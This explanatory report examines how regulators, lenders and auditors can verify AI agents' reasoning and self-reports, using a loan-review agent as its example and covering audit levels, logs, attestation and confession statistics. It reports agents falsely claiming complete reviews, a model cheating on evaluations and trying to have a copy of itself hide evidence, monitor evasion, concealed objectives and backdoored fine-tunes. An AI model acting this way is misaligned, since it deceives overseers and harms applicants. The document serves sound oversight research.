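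When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model sometimes succeeded. OpenAI has not reported that Astra evades them in ordinary work, and it found no sign of hidden messages inside innocent-looking reasoning. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

OpenAI adds that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. That is encouraging, but some of the drop could come from reasoning that reveals less if OpenAI identified misbehaviour by judging the chain of thought, as it did in such tasks for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may be both better aligned and less revealing in its reasoning, and the number of flags alone isn't enough to separate the two effects.

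The trend may vary between companies. Cheng reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is better at controlling its reasoning than any other current model, and that nobody knew this when it was released because the benchmark did not exist yet. Lenders may therefore have relied on models' written reasoning for months before anyone measured how much the models could shape it.

### What written reasoning still reveals

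Written reasoning is still useful for oversight. AISI found that monitors that read GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning remained effective at catching unwanted actions, while monitors that saw only its actions were much less reliable. The monitors worked better with the raw reasoning than with a summary. OpenAI's own tests gave the same result. Several of the findings above, including the 76% figure, were possible only because somebody could compare the model's reasoning with its message.

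Hint tests may also make written reasoning look less informative than it is. A model can copy a hinted answer without working anything out, so it has little need to write about the hint. A long calculation or a complicated deception is harder to carry out without writing down the steps. AISI estimated that, without any written reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol could solve mathematical problems that would take a person up to about 3.6 minutes, compared with 2.3 minutes for GPT-5.5. If that holds outside mathematics, most longer tasks should leave some trace in the written reasoning.

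This is less reassuring for loan applicants. A person can compare one payslip with one income figure in a few seconds, so a model could probably do it without writing out its reasoning. The decisions that people most often want explained may be simple enough for a model to make in the same way.

Written reasoning is therefore best used to find things to check. If the agent wrote that it would skip the remaining eleven documents, the lender can confirm this in the log. If the agent did not mention them, the lender has learned very little and should not tell the applicant that the reasoning showed a complete review.

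### Testing an explanation by changing the input

The Court suggested that companies explain how different data would have changed the result. Such an explanation has the practical advantage of being testable. If the lender tells the applicant that a higher income would have led to approval, the lender can check this by raising the income in a copy of the file and running the agent again.

The lender should run each version several times, since the same model can give different answers to the same file. For the applicant with the payslip from a month of unpaid leave, the results might look like this:

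| Version of the file | Recommended refusals in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Original | 18 |
| Tax return shows twice the income | 18 |
| Payslip from a normal month replaces the one from unpaid leave | 2 |

Replacing the payslip lowers the refusal rate from 90% to 10%, while doubling the income on the tax return doesn't change it. The lender can now give the applicant a useful explanation that doesn't require either of them to read or trust the agent's account. The recommendation depended on one payslip, and the tax return had no effect on it. The applicant can reply that the payslip was unusual and ask the lender to consider the tax return.

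The test can't show why the tax return had no effect. The agent may not have opened it, or may have read it and given it no weight, and only the log can show which. Also, if either of two bad payslips was enough for a refusal, replacing one at a time would change nothing, and the lender might wrongly conclude that neither mattered. And if the tax return contradicts every payslip, the agent might find the file suspicious and recommend refusal for that new reason.

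The lender must also run the test on the same model, with the same instructions and software, that it used for the original decision. If the provider has replaced the model, the results describe a different system. The loan officer's part is harder to repeat, because an officer who remembers the case can't judge it afresh. The lender would have to ask the officer for reasons separately and record them when the decision is made.

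A lender can also design its process to depend less on the model's account. It could restrict the agent to copying figures from the documents, with a source for each, and apply a fixed published rule to those figures. The rule would then supply the reason for the refusal, and the applicant could check every figure against their own copies of the documents.

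## What can outside auditors check, and with what access?

A lender can test its agent's explanations because it runs the agent and holds the logs. An outside auditor sees only what the company provides, unless the auditor works for a regulator that can demand more, such as the EU's AI Office. The auditor has to take everything else on trust or leave it out of its conclusions.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

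In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed grading audits of leading AI companies by AI Assurance Level, from AAL-1 to AAL-4. The level measures how confident the auditor can be in the findings, so an audit at a high level could still find that a company's safeguards are very poor.

Much of the difference between the levels comes from access to the model. An auditor with black-box access can send prompts and read the output. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals, and white-box access adds all of them, including the weights.

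| | AAL-1 (limited) | AAL-2 (moderate) | AAL-3 (high) | AAL-4 (very high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
| Access | Black-box access to several versions, including their reasoning; a few internal documents | Grey-box access; samples of logs and training data; records of decisions; staff in several departments | White-box access to all models; any system, decision or relevant employee | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs and short-notice visits to facilities |
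| Methods | The auditor's own tests; limited attempts to break safeguards; a few interviews | Reruns of company tests; extensive attacks; checks for deliberate underperformance and swapped models | Constant monitoring of models and computing use; review of major decisions as they happen | Several independent teams; hardware checks; unannounced inspections; rewards for whistleblowers |
| Can detect | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in documents | Negligence; cherry-picked results; policies that staff don't follow | Most concealment; large secret training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs |
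| Can miss | Abilities that are hard to bring out; any intentional concealment | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud | Collusion; compromised monitoring or hardware | Evasion techniques and cryptographic flaws that nobody knows about |
| Estimated cost | $300,000–$600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
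| Readiness, as forecast in January 2026 | Ready | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly early 2027 | Possibly late 2027 |

The costs are loose estimates, and the dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 assumed that significant investment would begin soon.

An AAL-1 auditor largely accepts the company's statements as true. If staff state in writing that the training data contained no customer files, the auditor can check this against other documents but not against the data itself. An AAL-2 auditor uses the company's documents to decide where to look, then bases its conclusions mainly on evidence it gathers itself. It still assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving it and that the areas it sampled resemble the rest.

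AAL-3 should catch most concealment, but a very sceptical outsider would not rely on it when the stakes were very high. Of the levels Brundage and colleagues propose, only AAL-4 is designed to detect active deception by a well-funded company with a strong motive to cheat. They borrowed that standard from arms control and suggest it could one day help verify an agreement between the United States and China.

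Model self-reports are also hard to check at the lowest level. An AAL-1 auditor could ask the lender's agent for a confession, but would probably have no log to compare it with. An AAL-2 auditor with samples of test logs could compare the agent's confessions with what it did in those tests.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because an accurate finding about one model can give a misleading picture of the risk. An audit limited to ChatGPT would have missed the internal prototype that carried out most of the Hugging Face intrusion. A finding can also go out of date when a company changes a filter, a tool or a system prompt, even if the model stays the same, so they propose that a certificate lapse or drop to a lower grade after any important change.

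### Which audits have taken place

One of the first AAL-1 audits, according to Brundage and colleagues, was METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. No auditor appears to have published an audit labelled AAL-2.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot that covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, including how they used those models internally. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge.

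The pilot went further than a typical AAL-1 audit because it covered internal models at four companies. But its assessment period was only a month, while AAL-2 calls for several, and it concentrated on one kind of risk, so it is better described as a step towards AAL-2 than as an example of it.

Later publications still treat broad audits as a goal. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* recommended that Google DeepMind establish an independent audit. In October 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* described the scope of AAL-2 and above as the most expansive that anyone had called for. Brundage's organisation, AVERI, planned some pilots, but Brundage explains in *The Launch of AVERI* that it doesn't aim to become the auditor.

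Government testers get deeper access in some areas. In May 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) notes that the companies may supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Testers can use these versions to measure what a model could do if its safeguards failed. But the agreements concern national security, so they would not cover an agent that skips payslips.

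### Rerunning the company's tests

An AAL-2 auditor reruns a sample of the company's internal evaluations to verify that the company ran them as described. This can expose invented or cherry-picked results, but it can't show that the tests measured the right thing.

The size of the sample matters a great deal. Suppose a company reports 100 test results, five of them false, and the auditor reruns ten at random. The chance that all five false results fall outside the sample is:

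(90/100) × (89/99) × (88/98) × (87/97) × (86/96) ≈ 0.58

The auditor would therefore catch at least one false result only about 42% of the time. To raise that to 95%, it would have to rerun 45 of the 100 tests. These figures are optimistic because they assume a rerun always exposes a false result. A model's answers vary from run to run, so a company could blame chance for a small difference.

The auditor also has to choose the sample and keep it secret until the company has handed over its results. At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had only black-box access and mostly ran their own tests. Rerunning the company's tests also requires its prompts, software and settings.

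### Matching the audited model to the one in use

Auditors learn little about a product if the company gave them a different model. To check for this, they can send the same prompts many times to the audited model and to the public service, then compare how often each answer appears. If the audited model begins its answer to some question with "yes" in 700 of 1,000 runs and the public service does so in 550, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

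A system prompt or filter in the public service could make its answers differ from the audited model's, so a difference doesn't prove that the company swapped the model. A close match shows only that the two behave alike on the prompts tested. The auditor should also send some prompts from ordinary customer accounts. Otherwise, the company could recognise the auditor and give it a safer model, as Volkswagen's software detected laboratory tests.

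In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested a related form of cheating, in which a developer answers an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. They trained 1,500 small classifiers, and detectors to tell honest responses from substituted ones. Access to the classifiers' inner layers mattered more than extra queries or larger detectors. An auditor who sees only outputs might therefore be unable to make up for the missing access with more queries, although language models could behave differently from these small classifiers.

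Signatures are part of the AAL-2 proposal, not a routine step in current audits.

### Reading activations

An auditor who can read a model's activations can look for signs that it is lying. Goyal and colleagues trained lie detectors on four open language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. They varied how many layers the detector could read, how many labelled answers it learned from, and its size. Access to one hidden layer brought most of the benefit, while extra data and larger detectors helped modestly. More access did not always help detect kinds of lies missing from the training data.

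Companies could use this result in negotiations, because it suggests an auditor may need one layer's activations rather than the whole model. But a detector's warning is only a reason to investigate, since the AI Security Institute's detectors often did little better than guessing on models trained to lie.

Deeper access can also reveal things that a model's answers do not show. Goyal and colleagues cite an exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data found its hidden objective, while a team that could only send it prompts did not. AuditBench allows similar comparisons across many models. Researchers use these techniques regularly on open models, but few outside auditors had such access to commercial models at the end of 2025.

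Not every audit needs access to the model's weights. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers and estimated how differently each treated two groups of people. The number of queries and the size of the auditor's tool affected the accuracy of these estimates more than the level of access did. The classifiers were simple and trained on invented data, but the result suggests that a regulator checking a lender for discrimination should ask for permission to submit many test applications before asking for the model's weights.

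### Tamper-evident logs

A log is good evidence only if nobody can quietly change it afterwards. In a tamper-evident log, the software computes a short fingerprint, called a hash, from each entry and the fingerprint before it:

*h*ₙ = *H*(entry *n*, *h*ₙ₋₁)

Changing any entry changes its fingerprint and every later one. Suppose the lender sends the latest fingerprint to an auditor every evening. If the lender later inserts entries showing that the agent opened the other eleven documents, the log will no longer produce the fingerprint the auditor holds.

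This proves that nobody altered the record after that evening, but not that the record was true or complete. If the agent faked a tool call and the software recorded it, the log would preserve the fake. The entries should therefore come from the document server, which sends the files and can record each request.

The technique is simple for one lender but much harder to apply to everything a large AI company runs, and Brundage and colleagues reserve this broader use for AAL-4. Auditors at AAL-3 would already look for signs of secret training runs by comparing the company's total computing power with its recorded uses, much as the IAEA looks for missing plutonium.

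### Hardware attestation

Attestation uses a computer chip to prove which software or model is running, in three steps:

1. The chip computes a fingerprint of the files it has loaded.
2. It signs the fingerprint with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it.
3. The auditor verifies the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the fingerprint with that of the model it audited.

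A statistical signature shows that two models behave alike, while attestation can prove that their files are identical. But the proof covers only the machines that take part, and it relies on trusting the manufacturer and on nobody having tampered with the chip. AAL-4 auditors would destroy some chips to look for tampering. Attestation also provides no evidence that the model is safe or that its self-reports are honest.

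Alan Chan of GovAI suggests using attestation for system prompts, so that outsiders could confirm that a chatbot runs on the instructions its developer published. This could have exposed the unauthorised change to Grok's prompt, if xAI had published the approved version. Chan warns that it might slow the service down.

OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has tested a related method with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. The method uses secure enclaves, sealed areas of a chip where an evaluator can test a model without seeing the weights or revealing the test questions. Brundage and colleagues note that these trials covered only small systems not in commercial use. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) cites research on running whole safety benchmarks this way.

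### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, before its general release. OpenAI let METR send prompts to the final model and to a version without safeguards. OpenAI also shared the model's full reasoning and answered a questionnaire about risk. This resembles AAL-1 access.

METR tried to measure the model's "time horizon", the length of task that it completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a person. The model cheated more than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted such attempts:

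| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Not given; beyond the range the tasks can reliably measure |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied, that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models. An important conclusion of the outside evaluation therefore depended partly on results the company reported itself.

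METR notes that the wording of tasks and prompts can influence how often a model cheats. With more time, METR could therefore have closed the loopholes and rerun the tasks, though the model might then have found new ones. Krywko (2026), in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, describes AI systems as changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected the model's misbehaviour and shared incidents from internal use, including some in which the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. But METR would not necessarily be reassured if a later model seemed to misbehave less, because that model might only be better at evading detection. METR thinks evaluators cannot check this in an ordinary evaluation before release, because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

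Another evaluator, Apollo Research, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 did. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* cites the warning in OpenAI's system card that the model may just have been less likely to say so when it recognised a test.

### Whether a model's answers help the auditor

An auditor with little time could ask the model itself where to look, though its answer may be wrong. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, measured how well models predict their own behaviour. In one example, adding a misleading remark to a maths problem led GPT-5.5 to change its answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten trials, and Gemini 3.1 Pro to do so in all ten. When asked whether the remark would change their answer, both models said it would not.

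Zeng and colleagues scored each model's predictions of its own behaviour by how far they beat a simple rule that ignores the individual question. If edits change a model's answers 5% of the time, always predicting "no change" is right 95% of the time but earns a skill score of zero. Current models showed some skill, and reinforcement learning improved it in three families of open models. But a Qwen model sometimes predicted a Llama model's behaviour better than the Llama model did, so the training had not clearly given models special access to their own workings.

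The researchers then gave some of these self-reports to an automated auditor, an AI model that tries to provoke unsafe behaviour. In the reports, the model under test had answered questions about what it might overlook and what kind of pressure could make it break its rules. The reports sometimes gave the auditor useful ideas to test, but the improvement was small and depended on the setting. Zeng and colleagues call these results preliminary.

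An automated auditor wastes only a few attempts on a wrong suggestion from the model, so even unreliable answers may be worth collecting. They become harmful if the auditor stops checking areas the model described as safe. Zeng and colleagues recommend testing every self-report before acting on it, and warn that an attacker could use the same answers to find the model's weak points.

### Why companies limit access

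Companies have good reasons to restrict what auditors see. Model weights are valuable, and anyone who steals them can run the model without its safeguards. Brundage and colleagues know of at least two leading AI companies that have had research secrets stolen. Training data can include personal information that privacy law protects, and export controls may prevent foreign auditors from seeing certain material. An auditor that works for several competitors could also carry ideas from one to another.

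Ordinary access to a model carries risks too. Goyal and colleagues list research in which people who could only send prompts extracted training data, copied a model's abilities into another model, or learned how to defeat its safeguards. Alan Chan writes that publishing a list of the measures a company monitors could help attackers avoid them.

These are stronger arguments against publishing information than against showing it to an auditor under controlled conditions. Companies negotiating a merger let selected people examine their secrets in sealed "clean rooms". AI companies could similarly require auditors to work on company premises or on monitored devices, with penalties for leaks. Some risk of leaks would remain, and it grows with the number of auditors.

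Cost is a weaker objection for the largest companies. A $1 million AAL-2 audit is 0.2% of $500 million, the annual revenue above which California's main duties apply. The audit also takes staff time, and the shortage of qualified auditors may be a bigger constraint than the fee. For a small company that builds a lending agent on someone else's model, $1 million could be prohibitive.

### Who pays and who controls publication

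Auditors usually depend on the companies they examine. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that AI safety claims still rely entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies selected. That is overstated, because British and American government bodies also run tests, though they too need companies to cooperate. METR discloses on its website that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have provided it with access and tokens, which let it use their models.

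Brundage and colleagues accept that an auditor's payment must not depend on the result, but consider this insufficient because the auditor may still expect to lose the next contract, or its access, if its report is harsh. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees counts as a threat to its independence. If all clients paid equal fees, an auditor would need at least ten to stay within the 10% limit, which is difficult with so few leading developers. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay the auditor.

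AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, requires them to disclose conflicts of interest such as financial dependence. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, the standard sets conditions for access to systems, data and documentation, but doesn't require access to the development process or the people who built the system.

On 29 September 2026 the White House released an accord with large AI companies that calls for outside auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who qualifies or what independence requires. A company could hire the firm that helped design its safety controls, agree on a narrow scope and still meet the commitment. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited audits and would profit from stricter rules, but the objection still holds. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting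 Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) also warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people.

A company can also influence what an auditor publishes. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR understood informally that the reviewers would check only for confidential information, and METR did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

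OpenAI set tighter limits on the outside inquiry into the Hugging Face intrusion. Goyal and colleagues report that three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. Auditors can reduce the harm from such limits by describing what is missing. METR stated in its report on the four companies that, except where noted, it had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

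### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Auditors also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Kelvin Chan, Associated Press, 2026) gives both sides' accounts of the dispute.

OpenAI said it dismissed the researchers for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not specify what the researchers had done.

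The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak wrote that the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face intrusion. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored, and the researchers' letter said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. The researchers feared that the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety, and urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors work inside the company.

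The two accounts may be partly compatible, since an employee can break a confidentiality policy while doing a legitimate job. Without seeing the messages and the policy, outsiders can't tell whether that happened or whether the policy was a pretext.

The dispute could affect audits whichever account is right. From AAL-2 upwards, auditors interview staff to check whether daily practice matches the documents. Employees who don't know which answers could get them fired will probably say less. An access agreement could reduce that risk by listing what staff may tell the auditor and letting the auditor speak to them without a manager present.

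## What should a regulator verify before accepting a model's report as evidence?

A regulator that can't get frank answers from a company's employees may seek its models' own reports of misconduct instead. US federal courts similarly have to decide whether to accept AI output as evidence, and the committee that drafts their evidence rules has come close to writing an official checklist for this.

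### A draft rule for American courts

Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, expert testimony must rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods. An expert who uses an AI tool must therefore show that the tool is reliable. A party could avoid this requirement by presenting the tool's output without an expert, for instance through a witness who ran a face recognition program without knowing how it works. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) drafted Rule 707 to close this gap. It would apply Rule 702's tests to AI output whenever the same conclusion from a human would count as expert testimony.

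Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, a law firm's summary, the committee voted 8–1, with the Justice Department dissenting, to publish the rule for public comment from August 2025 to February 2026. Some commenters saw no problem to solve yet. Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, replied that parties already present AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. In May 2026 the committee revised the draft but did not advance it, and the revised version would need another round of comments. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee then scheduled an October symposium on whether courts need the rule at all, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory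 Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that by early November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project.

The revised draft would normally require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output. In exceptional cases, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests with a low error rate. The committee's explanatory note lists what judges should consider:

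- whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar enough to the case
- which records the system keeps and deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output
- whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested it, and whether the opposing side can get access
- whether the opposing side has received enough information about how and why the system works

The committee also distinguishes authenticity from reliability. A certificate can prove that a particular computer process produced some output, but the output may still be wrong. Hardware attestation doesn't show that an output is correct either.

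Even if Rule 707 took effect, it might not cover many confessions, because a statement like "I opened three of the fourteen documents" is fact rather than expert opinion. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026) summarises a different proposal by Vanderbilt law professor Jeffrey Bellin. Bellin points out that no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit. He would treat such statements as hearsay, a statement made outside the courtroom that a party offers as true, which courts generally exclude but with many exceptions. Under his proposal, a loan officer who testified that the lender's agent reported a full review would need an exception that covered the agent's statement. The committee, however, thinks the hearsay rule probably doesn't apply, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine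 an AI process.

### Seven things to verify

A regulator can take several criteria from the committee, and others from Brundage and colleagues' audit proposals and Ferrara's introspection experiments. These sources are mostly about AI evidence, audits or introspection in general, so applying them to an agent's confessions requires some inference. Two checklist items are entirely inferences from experiments.

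| What to verify | What the regulator would ask for | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The model that wrote the report is the one in use | Attestation or a comparison of outputs; the system prompt, tools and adapters | Published: Brundage and colleagues |
| The report is complete and nobody has altered it | Sealed originals and a record of every request | Published in part: the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules. The record of requests is an inference |
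| The questions cover the legal duty | The exact wording, next to the text of the duty | Inference from confession experiments |
| The error rates come from violations that someone identified independently | The miss rate, the false confession rate and the test cases | Published: the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules and Ferrara. The sample size is standard statistics |
| The tests resemble real use | A comparison of test files with real ones | Published: the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules and Brundage and colleagues |
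| The developer has not trained the model towards clean reports | Training rewards, graders' instructions and the reasons for choosing a version | Inference from Google's training accident |
| The company renews the results after each update | Versions, dates and the conditions under which results expire | Published: Brundage and colleagues |

### The right model and the whole report

A test of confessions applies to the lender's agent only if the tested agent had the same model, system prompt, tools and adapters. How the lender requests the confession also matters. In OpenAI's method, the model that did the work writes the confession in the same session. Barak and colleagues explain that the model can then draw on internal processing that never appeared in its written reasoning, but they have not measured how much this helps. If the lender instead gives a finished transcript to a fresh copy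 of the model, that copy has only the text and may miss violations at a different rate.

The model in use can also differ from the tested one in ways its developer doesn't know about. Some developers let customers fine-tune models through an online service, which a customer can use to teach a model to answer harmful requests in cipher, with training data that looks harmless or is unreadable. Shenoy and colleagues built nine such models and questioned them using their introspection adapter, and software condensed the answers into five guesses. The guesses included the hidden behaviour in 57.8% of attempts, and at least once for seven of the nine models. None of the models mentioned the cipher, so an auditor would have learned that the model complied with harmful requests but not how to make it do so.

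The regulator needs every report because a model can give different reports on the same file. Suppose the lender's agent discloses a violation in 90% of its reports, independently each time. If the lender requests three reports and files the most favorable one, all three disclose the violation only 0.9³ ≈ 73% of the time, so the chance that the filed report omits it rises from 10% to 27%. With ten requests, it rises to 65%. A hash check would not detect this selection because the filed report is unedited. To prevent it, the software that sends the requests should log each one, including those whose answers the lender discarded.

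### Questions that match the duty

Suppose the law requires the lender to check stated income against every document in the file. Asking the agent "Did you complete the task?" isn't enough, because an agent that treated three documents as sufficient could answer yes. The lender could instead tell the agent to "list each document and state whether you opened it," then check each line against the log. But an agent can open a document without comparing its figures with the application, so the lender also needs to ask whether it compared them.

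The wording of a question can change a model's answer even when the reporting duty stays the same. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* tested three wordings of a question on models with 14 different planted behaviours, and confession rates varied greatly with both the behaviour and the wording. When Blandfort and Pawar asked models directly about their own tendencies, the models almost always denied them on two of the evaluations. Asking the models only to compare two situations raised the correlation between their answers and their actual behaviour from 0.04 to 0.22, perhaps because a comparison doesn't require a model to state its own incriminating rate.

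An error rate applies only to the questions used to measure it, so a lender that rewrites those questions needs a new test. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own criteria instead of only checking the company's, and to protect those criteria against gaming. A regulator could publish the duty and the general form of the questions but keep some test cases secret so that developers can't train on them.

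The regulator must also decide what counts as an admission. Barak and colleagues sort confessions into five categories. In a full admission, the model lists the bad behaviour as a failure to meet an objective. It may instead mention the behaviour elsewhere, express uncertainty about it, leave it out or deny it. An agent might write under "uncertainties" that it relied mainly on recent payslips. If the developer counts this as an admission, the measured miss rate falls even though the agent hasn't changed. So the regulator should set the scoring rule before anyone sees the results.

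### What a confession or a clean report is worth

The figures in this example are invented. The lender's agent handles 10,000 loan files and commits a violation in 1% of them by claiming a full review it had not done. The lender requests a confession for every file. The agent falsely confesses in 2% of compliant files. The table compares an agent that confesses 90% of its violations with one that confesses 20%.

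| | Confesses 90% | Confesses 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Violations confessed | 90 | 20 |
| Violations not confessed | 10 | 80 |
| False confessions | 198 | 198 |
| Share of confessions that are true | 31% | 9% |
| Share of silent files that hide a violation | 0.10% | 0.82% |

Only 31% of the better agent's confessions are true, because compliant files outnumber violations by 99 to 1. Even a small error rate on so many compliant files produces more false confessions than there are violations.

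In general, let π be the share of files with a violation, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false confession rate. Then:

share of confessions that are true = π(1 − *m*) / [π(1 − *m*) + (1 − π)*f*]

share of silent files that hide a violation = π*m* / [π*m* + (1 − π)(1 − *f*)]

For the better agent, the second formula gives 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.9702), or about 0.10%.

A lender that used the worse agent could truthfully state that more than 99% of the files with no confession were compliant. But 99% of all its files were compliant, so the absence of a confession lowered the risk of a violation only from 1% to 0.82%. A regulator should therefore ask how much a clean report lowers the risk, as well as how low the risk is.

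The regulator also needs an independent estimate of π, for example from checking a random sample of files against the logs. If half of the files contained violations, 9.3% of the better agent's silent files would contain one, even with the same error rates. Rates can be far above 1%. In tests by Smyth and colleagues, agents falsely claimed a full review in about 36% of runs.

The miss rate alone is not enough, because an agent that confessed in every file would have a miss rate of zero and provide no information. Ferrara included sham runs for this reason. When an agent confesses equally often in compliant files and in violations, the second formula always gives π, so the agent's silence doesn't change the regulator's estimate.

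### How many known violations a test needs

If a developer claims a miss rate below 1%, the regulator can test the claim on violations it already knows about. Suppose the true miss rate is 1%. The chance that the model confesses all of *n* independent violations is then 0.99ⁿ. For 95% confidence, this chance must be no more than 5%:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The regulator therefore needs a test with 299 known violations and no misses. If the model misses one, the number of violations needed rises to 473. A test with only 100 violations and no misses supports a claim that the miss rate is below 3%.

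Collecting 300 real violations at a violation rate of 1% means checking about 30,000 files. A lender that can easily compare that many files with its logs hardly needs confessions to find unread documents. Confessions would be more useful for faults that logs don't show, such as a bad reason for choosing one income figure over another, but independent examples of those faults are the hardest to collect.

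The violations also have to be independent of each other. A developer could run the agent ten times on each of 30 files and present 300 results. If all ten runs on a file always gave the same result, the test would contain only 30 independent results. Even with no misses, 30 results can only support a claim that the miss rate is below about 10%.

Cases for measuring the false confession rate are easier to find because compliant files are plentiful. Someone still has to confirm that those files are compliant without relying on the agent's report.

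### Planted violations and real ones

A tester could reach 300 by planting violations. The tester could make eleven documents impossible to open and see whether the agent admits the gap, but the agent would have an innocent explanation for it. The tester could also instruct the agent to skip the documents and deny it, but an agent that lies on instruction may readily confess when then instructed to be honest. A regulator would be more worried about an agent that had learned in training to skip documents and hide it, because work that looked finished earned a higher score.

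Even models trained to conceal something may not be good substitutes. *Did you lie?* reviewed seven families of such models and found limited evidence that they held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. A model trained to claim that the sky is green might have come to believe it, or might have learned the sentence as a reflex. In either case, a test on that model would not measure how well a method exposes deliberate concealment.

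The researchers therefore trained 13 models that mentioned the hidden fact in their reasoning before denying it in their answer. One always assumed the user was a woman and used feminine forms when translating the user's sentences into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. This is better evidence of concealment, but the method can only confirm lies that leave a readable trace, so the test set excludes the lies a regulator would most need to know about, those that leave none.

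The way a behaviour enters a model also affects how often the model reports it. With Shenoy and colleagues' adapter, reporting rates for two behaviours fell from 22% and 26% to 8% and 10% when the behaviour was already in the base model used to train the adapter. These behaviours were artificial, but a fault from a developer's ordinary training would also be in the base model from the start. Tests with newly added faults could therefore make such an adapter look better than it is.

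Planted violations can also differ from real ones in more ordinary ways. Test files may be short and neatly scanned, while real applications may include blurred photographs and pass through several subagents.

A regulator can reduce these problems by combining planted violations with real ones from logs, complaints and whistleblowers. Some of the planted cases should come from a separate team that tries to make the agent conceal them. The developer should report a separate miss rate for each source, because averaging a 1% rate on planted violations with a 15% rate on real ones would understate the rate for real ones.

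### Training towards clean reports

If the lender's agent confesses in 150 files after an update, down from 288, it may be skipping fewer documents or admitting fewer of the skips. Only an independent count of the violations can show which. In Google's accidental training run, penalizing written reasoning made a model mention fewer of its shortcuts, and penalizing confessions could have a similar effect.

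To check for pressure towards concealment, a regulator would need to read the definitions of the training rewards and the instructions given to the people or models that graded the reports. It should also ask how the developer chose which version to release. A developer that trains five versions and releases the one with the fewest confessions may have selected for concealment even if training never penalised an admission.

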